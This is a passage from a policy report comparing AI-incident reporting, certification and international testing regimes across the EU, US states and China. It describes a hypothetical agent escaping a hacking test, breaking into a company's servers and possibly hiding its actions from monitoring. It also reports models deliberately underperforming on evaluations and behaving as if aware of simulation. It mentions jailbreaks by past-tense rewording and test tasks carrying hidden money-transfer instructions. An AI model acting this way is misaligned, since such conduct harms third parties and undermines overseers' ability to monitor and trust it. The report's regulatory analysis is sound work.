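| Incident reporting | Code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Not among the dated commitments | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents, by the operator of the affected network |
| Inspection powers | Commission can demand documents, test models and order their withdrawal | None | None | None, but officials can ask for the redacted audit report | None | Officials can inspect services and demand explanations |
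| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None | 10 million yuan, or suspension of the service |

All three American states also require developers to report an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

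### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose that on Wednesday 6 January 2027 an American developer finds that an agent has left the closed environment of a hacking test, broken into a delivery company's servers and copied some files. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The model behind the agent is not yet on sale.

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which their laws define identically as any of four kinds of event. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The third is loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows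 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A small break-in at a delivery company meets none of these definitions on its own, so the developer would probably not have to file a report about it in California, New York or Illinois.

The answer could change if the agent had hidden its actions from the developer's monitoring. The laws exclude deception in a test designed to bring it out, but a hacking test has a different purpose, so the exclusion probably would not apply. The developer would still have to judge whether its own model's deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it would not have to report the deception if it found that the risk had not increased.

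If the incident did qualify, the developer would have these deadlines:

- New York: 72 hours, until Saturday 9 January, to tell the AI office in the Department of Financial Services. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so.
- Illinois: also 72 hours, to tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, lists this duty as starting on 1 January 2027.
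- California: 15 days from discovery, until Thursday 21 January, to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

Incident reports have almost the same contents in all three states. The developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies and briefly describes it in plain language, so one document could serve all three. Before January 2027, only the California report would be compulsory.

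Even if the break-in did not qualify, it might become known in other ways. The developer might have promised in its framework to report such events, and breaking that promise would be a violation. If the break-in had changed the developer's assessment of internal risks, leaving that out of the next summary would make the summary misleading. The delivery company could also file a report, since Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers.

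In the EU, a developer's obligations depend first on whether the model is on the market. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If an agent accidentally escaped a test and reached another company's servers, the developer would say that the test was closed, while the Commission could reply that the escape had made it a real-world test. The Act's text does not make clear whether the exemption would still apply.

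The rules are clearer for a model already on sale in Europe. A developer that has signed the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, in this case by Monday 11 January. It could still argue that copying a few files was not serious. A developer that has not signed must report a serious incident "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days.

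The White House Accord's published schedule sets no date for reporting incidents. A signatory's auditor might ask about a break-in, but the schedule would not require the company to tell the government or the public.

China's 2023 measures do not cover a model that a company is still testing internally. The national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require the operator of the affected network to report. If the delivery company were Chinese, it would have to report a large enough incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. A Chinese developer would have to report a qualifying incident on its own network, but the rules do not clearly require it to report harm to someone else's.

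Most of the rules would apply to a more serious break-in, such as one in which the agent entered a hospital's computers and a patient was injured as a result. The three states would very likely treat this as loss of control causing injury, although their laws don't define "loss of control". The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines would apply, and if patients were still in danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. For a model on sale in the EU, the Code's deadline is two days if the agent seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

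In these two cases, the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but the delivery company's case would probably go unreported in both states.

### Where the rules overlap, conflict or are silent

The EU's and the American states' rules overlap most in what they require developers to do. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them include a safety framework, publication of at least a summary of it, risk assessment, and risk reduction. The comparison did not include the White House Accord or China's measures. Because of this overlap, a developer can prepare much of its evidence once and use it in the EU, California and New York, although no agreement obliges one regulator to accept evidence that another has seen.

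CSIS argues that the frameworks developed together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners involved, and does not think the EU exported this model. Bengio supported California's stricter SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then worked on the European Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto. This explanation is plausible, and it may also explain why the shared measures are modest. Most were already company practice, and the proposals that companies resisted hardest, such as SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, were dropped.

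Many apparent conflicts are only differences in strictness. A developer can meet every reporting deadline by meeting the shortest one, and can keep documents for the ten years the EU requires instead of the five that American rules typically require. This costs money but doesn't force the developer to break one law to obey another.

The rules overlap less in the models and harms they cover. The EU's rules cover more models and, according to CSIS, a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A framework written for California could therefore be incomplete in Europe. Using a European framework in California is less of a problem, although the American laws require developers to publish their frameworks, while the Code mostly requires them to give theirs to the regulator.

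US export controls could conflict with EU law. If Washington again barred foreigners from a model, the developer could not let the Commission's staff test it, even if the model was already on sale in Europe and EU law required access. China's content rules also make it hard to sell one product in all three jurisdictions, because a model that refuses politically sensitive questions would frustrate users elsewhere. A developer can make a separate Chinese version, but its tests for Chinese regulators then reveal little about the version it sells abroad.

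The largest gap is in serious incidents that fall short of catastrophe. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but none of the three state laws requires a developer to report a break-in like the one at the delivery company or to notify the victim.

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical incidents in all three states, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. Almost none of the states' requirements apply to models below that threshold. CSIS gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the three states cannot do so without changing their definitions.

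None of the three state laws requires officials to warn a foreign government. California and Illinois let officials share incident reports with state bodies and the federal government. New York's law lets the office decide whether to share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. If the agent had attacked a company in Shanghai, Chinese officials might have first heard about it from the victim.

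## Whether lessons from privacy carry over to frontier AI

Some writers already treat the privacy systems as a template for AI. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements under which the United States and Asian countries would accept models that the EU had approved, and lists these agreements alongside mutual adequacy findings for data. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global CBPRs From Data Transfers to the Future of Digital Governance* calls the Forum's certificates potentially the most promising tool for "all manner of regulatory and enforceability convergence".

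Such proposals rest on an analogy. The argument is that companies and governments join a scheme when joining brings a legal benefit, and that frontier AI resembles privacy in the ways that matter, so the model that did better in privacy will do better for AI. Even if the two fields are alike, adequacy may have done better in privacy because of the size of the EU's market, not because of how adequacy works. The claim about legal benefits is easier to defend than the claim that AI resembles privacy.

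### Legal benefits as a reason to join

In privacy, the scheme that gave companies legal access to European data attracted thousands of participants, while the CBPR attracted about 130. Writers on AI have proposed similar rewards. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer that joined a licensed private standards body would gain protection from liability, which the body could revoke if the developer broke its rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would instead reward governments, by allowing only countries whose rules an international agency had certified to import advanced AI chips.

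Economic theory gives some support to rewards of this kind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, observe that free riding is less of a problem in trade agreements than in agreements to supply something that benefits everyone, such as a stable climate. Governments might therefore use trade to enforce the second kind of agreement. They find that linking the two produces, at best, a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

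Rewards can attract members to a scheme, but membership is worth less in AI if some developers stay out. A company that joins a privacy scheme protects its own customers' data even if none of its competitors join. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower development is safer. In the main scenario, racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule on how much computing power labs use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

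Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The accord's audits could lower risk, but the accord does not limit speed, so each signatory gains as much as before from going faster. Almost every leading American developer has signed, which would be excellent uptake for a privacy scheme.

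### Where the harm falls and what crosses the border

A privacy breach mainly harms the people whose data a company sent abroad. Their government can protect them by stopping the transfer, as Ireland's regulator tried to do with TikTok. Some harms from AI are similar. If a foreign chatbot gives people in France dangerous medical advice, it harms the people who used it, and European regulators can keep it off the market.

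The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI can cause harm outside the country where it was built. An agent that escaped from a test, for example, could attack a hospital in a country that had never allowed the model to be sold. The scale of harm may also differ from that of privacy breaches. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if developers carried on as usual. The survey defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. These estimates are judgments, but a privacy breach would not be expected to cause deaths on that scale.

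The two fields also differ in what crosses the border. In privacy, data leaves a country that wants to protect it, so the European Commission studies the destination. An AI model arrives from abroad and may be dangerous, so an importing government would study its country of origin, much as it does with foreign toys or medicines. This is easier in one respect, because the Commission can test a model that a Brazilian company sells in Europe, whereas it can't test how Brazil's courts will treat a European's complaint next year. It can do much less about a model that a developer abroad uses only internally, because that model hasn't entered Europe.

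### A handful of developers

Privacy law applies to almost every organisation that keeps records about people. Regulators cannot visit them all, which is a good reason to let accountability agents certify companies. Frontier AI, by contrast, has very few developers. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. A government could examine each developer itself, so it has less need to delegate certification.

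The CBPR's main problem, persuading thousands of companies to apply, hardly arises in frontier AI, which has few developers. But each refusal matters much more than in privacy, because a single absent developer could account for a large share of the risk. A certifier with six possible clients would also depend heavily on each of them, which makes the conflict of interest worse than it is for CBPR agents.

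Frontier AI developers are concentrated in two countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes about 65% of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24% to China. In privacy, the EU held the data that companies elsewhere wanted, but in AI it is mostly a customer, with a large market and few of the firms it wants to regulate.

### Whether anyone can measure compliance

A CBPR agent can read a company's privacy policy and see whether it mentions third parties. An AI auditor can similarly check whether a developer ran the tests promised in its safety framework, but it is much harder to tell whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model.

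The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons for this gap. First, tests may not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and some models have deliberately underperformed on them in experiments. Second, good scores may not predict behaviour in use. Researchers who trained models to sound warmer found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot think of every way a model might fail. Researchers have got past safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

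*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI testing with clinical trials and aviation and finds more disagreement about what an AI test should measure than about the aim of a drug trial or the standard for a safe aircraft. Privacy has a related problem, since the Commission could read Brazil's safeguards against surveillance but had little evidence of how well they worked.

If the test is poor, making its result valid in many countries does harm. A developer could use one uninformative certificate everywhere, and regulators might rely on it instead of asking their own questions.

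### How far testing touches state secrets

Adequacy decisions already involve national security, since American surveillance led the EU's top court to strike down two data-transfer agreements with the United States. But the Commission and the courts could assess that surveillance from published laws and the powers of oversight bodies, without knowing whom the intelligence agencies were watching.

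AI testing can involve secret information. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers may have to ask it to do part of the work. To check the test, a foreign regulator would need to see the questions, and the answers could show how useful the model would be in a cyberattack.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Ding, examines American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

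Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort safety work by how closely it is tied to making models more capable. Governments could share incident procedures, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms fairly freely. Research on aligning advanced models and making them more reliable is harder to share, because a rival could use it to build better models. A joint scheme could therefore start with reporting and documentation, but these are the least useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

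Trust can also fail after governments have agreed to cooperate. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how common telegraph rules served many countries for decades. But in the First World War, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables and intercepted a secret German telegram that had travelled over British-controlled lines. The paper concludes that AI schemes should rely on verification and assume that trust will eventually break down.

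Privacy is therefore a good analogy for harms to a model's own users but a poor one for accidents that spread. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because we can learn from why it fails. The privacy approach fails here mainly because a country cannot protect itself from an accident abroad by refusing to do business with the place where it starts.

### The weakest link

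Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a public good is not always the sum of what people contribute. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level that the smallest contributor provides, so if the good is safety, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI, since unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk.

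A simple calculation shows why this matters for the choice of partners. Suppose that three jurisdictions develop frontier AI and that a serious accident in any of them would harm all three. Two have a 1% risk of such an accident each year and the third has a 5% risk. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one accident in a year is one minus the chance of none:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

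| Change | Yearly risks | Joint risk in a year | Joint risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1%, 1%, 5% | 6.9% | 51% |
| The two safer jurisdictions halve their risk | 0.5%, 0.5%, 5% | 5.9% | 46% |
| The two safer jurisdictions eliminate their risk | 0%, 0%, 5% | 5.0% | 40% |
| The riskiest jurisdiction reduces its risk to 1% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.0% | 26% |

An agreement between only the two safer jurisdictions cannot bring the joint risk below 5%, however strict they become. They do better by getting the riskiest one down to their own level, even if they don't reduce their own risk any further. A safety agreement therefore has to include the riskiest jurisdiction, whether or not the others trust its government. The privacy systems never had to do this, because the EU can protect Europeans' data without China's cooperation by fining companies that send it there.

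The calculation assumes, among other things, that accidents in different jurisdictions are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the same kind of formula for the separate parts of an AI system as naive, because developers who notice a failed attempt at something catastrophic will react. Similarly, a near miss in one country might make other governments more careful. Accidents could also have a common cause, such as a flaw in a technique that all developers use. In the extreme case, the safer jurisdictions would have accidents only in years when the riskiest one did. The joint risk would then be 5%, and the two safer jurisdictions could not reduce it by themselves.

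The comparison also overstates the riskiest jurisdiction's contribution, because that jurisdiction removes four percentage points of risk, while the other two together remove one by halving their risk and two by eliminating it. A one-point reduction is worth about the same anywhere, so this is not a weakest-link case in Hirshleifer's strict sense, where extra effort by the others would achieve nothing. The argument for concentrating on the riskiest jurisdiction is that it has more risk to remove and has probably not yet taken the cheapest precautions. If it had, the other two might be better places to spend money.

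A jurisdiction's risk depends on both the strength of its laws and how much frontier development takes place there, so the one with the weakest law isn't necessarily the riskiest. A small country with no AI rules and no developers adds almost no risk, while the United States and China both matter a great deal under any plausible estimate.

Getting the least careful country to join is difficult even when everybody would gain. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, discuss a laboratory game in which each player picks a number from one to seven. If everyone picks seven, each earns 130 points. A player who picks seven while someone else picks one earns only 10, but picking one guarantees 70. In repeated rounds the lowest number quickly falls close to one. The players want the same outcome, but they are afraid of being careful when someone else is not.

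Excluding careless players solves the problem in the laboratory, since those left out can no longer lower the group's result. A club of countries can keep out a careless member's AI products but not the effects of its accidents. When countries differ in what they gain and pay, Caparrós and Finus show that coordination alone is not enough, and the better-off may have to compensate the others. For the strict weakest-link case, Varian suggests setting a standard of due care and holding liable only those who fall short. Making parties pay for any failure regardless of care does not generally work in this case. A standard works better because it also lets everyone know what to expect of the others.

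Some safety work does not need every country to take part. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs such as better formal verification methods as "best-shot" goods, which one country can discover and everyone can use.

### Arbitrage against fragmentation

The calculation assumed that the riskiest jurisdiction's risk stayed at 5% while the others tightened their rules. If the stricter rules led some developers to move there, a form of regulatory arbitrage, and its risk rose to 6%, the joint risk would return to 6.9% and the two safer jurisdictions would have gained nothing.

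Governments can try to prevent regulatory arbitrage by applying their own rules to foreign companies, but if many do this, companies face conflicting demands. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that competition to lead in AI forces governments and companies to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choice as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement. A company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

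When many countries regulate, there are four possible outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion. They may harmonize their rules. One large market may set the rule for all, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or rules may diverge so far that companies must build separate products or leave some countries. Lancieri and colleagues expected governments to act independently on strategic matters and cooperate selectively, and thought a European standard was unlikely to spread worldwide in the near term. They also warned that harmonization could be the worst outcome if companies persuaded every government to adopt the same lax rules.

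It is unclear how often frontier developers would move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned of arbitrage towards countries with minimal oversight, but argues that the "wild west" of Chinese AI is largely a myth. China's review of public AI services before launch supports that argument. Moving would also let developers escape only some rules. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market wherever developers trained them, so a company can escape them only by giving up European customers. Rules on internal testing and use are probably easier to escape, and they matter most for preventing accidents before release.

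Identical rules do not end arbitrage either. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI under a national authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies will choose the most convenient sandbox if national authorities apply the same law differently. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator. The regulator's fines of about €4.5 billion count against that claim, although other countries' regulators had to insist on the largest one.

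Diverging AI rules, like diverging privacy laws, burden small firms most, according to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) and Faveri and colleagues. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala proposes that governments recognise one another's core safety standards. He also proposes that developers keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they train, test and monitor a model.

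The complaint about compliance costs is weaker for frontier developers than for companies that build products on their models, because a state report or a second safety framework is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue. The argument for reducing fragmentation at the frontier has more to do with safety. If each government runs different tests, none can easily tell whether a model that worried one of them should worry the others.

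### Different rules as experiments

Fragmentation may also have benefits, because governments can't learn from one another's mistakes if they all make the same one. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, makes this case using the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, made mortgage-backed securities attractive to banks, and banks in many countries bought them. In January 2007, such assets backed $1.2 trillion of short-term debt, and close to half of the sponsors were outside the United States. When American mortgages went bad, the losses spread across the world.

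Romano adds that a harmonized rule is slow to correct, since many countries must agree to each change. Faveri and colleagues found the same problem in a 2007 EU directive on environmental data. Its detailed specifications for static datasets later clashed with real-time sensors and machine learning. AI regulators know less about their subject than bank regulators did, and a standard they agree on this year could be out of date by next year.

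The same argument came up when the US Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, a proposal the Senate rejected in July 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), opponents argued that AI was changing so fast that trying out different policies was worth more than having uniform ones. The states' laws could now serve as such an experiment. If Illinois's compulsory audits find breaches that California's reports have missed, other governments will have a good reason to require audits too.

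However, state experiments need their failures to stay local. Justice Louis Brandeis, who popularized the idea of states as laboratories, welcomed trials "without risk to the rest of the nation", and Lawfare applies that condition to AI. A state can safely try out its own rules on how local schools or police use AI, but a weak rule on frontier development puts people elsewhere at risk without their consent. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer objects that strict state rules also affect the rest of the country, because companies nationwide end up following whatever the largest states demand.

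Governments also learn little from rare accidents about which rules work. A jurisdiction with a 5% yearly risk of an accident has a 60% chance of going ten years without one, against 90% for a jurisdiction with a 1% risk. After a decade, the careless government would probably look as successful as the careful one. If an accident did happen, it might be irreversible, in which case nobody could use the result to choose a better rule.

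The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* draws the opposite conclusion from irreversibility. It recommends relying on existing laws while evidence accumulates, because waiting keeps options open and premature rules impose costs that governments cannot undo. Some costs of regulation are permanent, such as the harm done when a medicine arrives years late, but a legislature can repeal a reporting duty, while the deaths from an accident that kills a million people are permanent. Romano's worry that every country will adopt the same flawed test and miss the same danger is a stronger objection to early rules.

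Both sides' concerns are compatible if governments agree on minimum rules and each decides what to add. Romano's earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes a looser arrangement for banks, in which a country could depart from the common standard after other countries' regulators had reviewed its plan. Those regulators would monitor the effects and disallow the departure if it raised the risk to the whole system. For frontier AI, regulators would need to detect rising risk before an accident happened, so they would have to rely on near misses and test results, which rival governments may be reluctant to share.

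## Certification and shared testing for frontier AI

Governments can already use crosswalks, company certificates, a common reporting form and a network of public testing institutes to reuse one another's evidence on AI. The tools with the widest membership cover developers' procedures. The institutes that test the models come from a handful of countries and depend on developers and their home governments for access to them.

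### Matching one framework to another

In January 2023 NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary framework that groups a company's work on AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Singapore has AI Verify, a set of process checks and software tests that companies run on their own systems. In October 2023 the two governments published a crosswalk showing how the NIST framework and AI Verify correspond. NIST has also matched its framework to ISO standards, including one on AI risk management and one on AI management systems.

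A company that has worked through AI Verify can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the American framework it has already covered. This saves compliance staff time, but the crosswalk provides no evidence about any model, because it only shows where the two texts deal with the same subject. Both may include robustness testing, for example, but one may require far more of it than the other. When the crosswalk came out, AI Verify's software could not test large language models, and Singapore later built a separate tool for them called Moonshot.

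In its *Policy Brief*, CEIMIA, the Montreal AI centre that published *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, urges standards bodies to produce crosswalks faster and governments to sign mutual recognition agreements so that companies can use AI audit results and certificates across borders. The agreements are much more demanding because they require regulators to accept someone else's judgment, which publishing a crosswalk does not.

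### Certificates for managing AI

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for management systems, the routines by which a company assigns responsibility and checks its own work. To comply, a company must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, and the certifier does a shorter check every year.

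Anthropic obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, in January 2025, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also certified. China adopted the same standard as a national standard in 2024, so developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can seek certification against the same requirements.

These requirements apply to the company rather than the model. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ISO 27001, an older information security standard that governs how a company manages security. AI rules also have to govern how a product behaves, and a model may respond unexpectedly to prompts that nobody tried during certification.

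Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. It records the finding, and a senior manager accepts the risk under the company's own procedure. The certifier would probably have no reason to withhold the certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Two developers with the same certificate could have models with very different capabilities. A regulator can still learn from the certificate that somebody is in charge of AI risk and that the company keeps records, so it can skip a basic inspection.

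### How accreditation carries a certificate abroad

A regulator in Brazil cannot inspect every certifier in South Korea. Accreditation bodies solve this problem by checking the competence of certifiers and laboratories in their own countries and then evaluating one another. Those that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has run the arrangement for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) has run the one for laboratories. The two organisations agreed to merge from January 2026.

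The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States and the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment have signed both arrangements, so a certifier in Ohio and one in Shanghai can have passed the same kind of examination. Few other safety arrangements include both countries on equal terms.

The arrangements cover specific activities, so recognition of a laboratory's toy tests does not extend to its other tests. ILAC's arrangement could in principle cover laboratories that test AI models. But an accreditation body needs a validated method to assess a laboratory, and testers have not agreed on one for dangerous capabilities.

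The arrangements also bind accreditation bodies, not governments. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which authorises electronic devices, voted to stop recognising test laboratories that China's government or other "foreign adversaries" own or control, even if they are accredited. The commission was concerned about national security, which peer evaluation of a laboratory's technical competence does not address. American officials would probably have the same concern about a Chinese certificate for a frontier model.

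### Who pays the assessor

Companies choose and pay their ISO certifiers, as they do accountability agents under the CBPR. ISO's rules forbid certifiers from advising a client on the management system they certify, and accreditation bodies can suspend careless certifiers. TRUSTe's skipped annual checks show that an assessor can neglect its work for years before a regulator acts.

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays auditors comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the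 factories they audited then cut their pollution.

Auditors in Gujarat had an instrument that could show whether a reading was false. AI auditors often have no such instrument, so a second team could disagree with the first without proving the first was careless or biased. Paying auditors from a central fund should still help, because they would no longer fear losing a client. Neither the White House Accord nor Illinois's audit law uses such a fund.

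### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with it. Companies fill in a seven-section questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

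The form is open to companies from any country, though no leading Chinese developer took part in the first round. It lets a company describe its practices once for readers in many countries. Companies answer in their own words, which makes the answers difficult to compare, and the OECD publishes them without an audit. A regulator can learn from them what a developer says it does, and can ask for proof if another law gives it the power to.

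### A network of public testers

Publicly funded testers do not depend on fees from developers. In November 2024, governments set up a network of such testers, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they have since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

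The network's new name reflects a focus on the science of testing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom coordinates the network. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated tests. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said the center would also continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

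The network has held three joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first in November 2024, on an open model from Meta. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise.

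*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise, which tested AI agents and involved nine members. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

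For the fraud and leakage strand, the testers drew 158 tasks from public collections and a new Kenyan set, split equally between the two risks. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, so a model could not pass by refusing everything. The tools were simulated, so mistakes caused no real harm.

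Two models acted as agents in nine languages. Two others graded the results, and human reviewers checked the grades. The institutes could therefore measure how often the model graders disagreed with people, which matters because people can't feasibly read every transcript in a large test. Seah and colleagues say the purpose was to improve methods and the scores were secondary.

Singapore ran the main tests on its own system and sent the results to the other members to review, while France and South Korea also tried variations. The members analysed the results for their own languages, so the exercise could measure how well machine graders did in each language. It was not designed to check whether two institutes using tests they built separately would reach the same result, which a government needs to know before it accepts a foreign result.

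### Whether two institutes get the same result

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by institutes in Singapore and South Korea. Each institute wrote six office tasks, and both ran all twelve, ten times with each of the same three agents. In one task, an agent had to send the minutes of a meeting to another company without revealing that its own side was considering a lawsuit. The institutes used the same pass criteria and the same AI model as grader, but built their testing systems separately.

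The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely. Singapore's figures for the Korean tasks exclude a few runs that hit a limit before finishing.

| Tasks written by | Agent | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
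| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and in the sixth they differ by 23. Both institutes ranked the agents in the same order on each set of tasks. If a regulator had required half of all runs to be flawless, agent B would have passed Singapore's tasks when tested in Singapore and failed them when tested in South Korea.

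On those tasks, agent B handled data safely in all of Singapore's runs and 98% of South Korea's, but the institutes disagreed about how often it finished the job properly. Their two systems differed in several ways, including how the agent could question the simulated user and how long it could work before the test cut it off. Baek and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

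The setups could also affect safety scores less visibly. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it, so the institutes left safety criteria out of the score when they did not apply. On Singapore's tasks, 13% of agent A's criteria were left out in South Korea and 2% in Singapore. Two institutes could therefore report similar safety scores even if the agent had fewer chances to fail in one institute's tests.

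Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on separately built systems. This is fair for the individual scores, but the rankings held up better. The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because the institutes shared tasks, criteria and a grader, and leaks of office data are easier to define than help with a weapon. Institutes that chose their own tests would probably agree less. The agents also sometimes behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. Agreement between institutes would not reveal this problem, since both could be misled in the same way.

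### What 24 countries have in place

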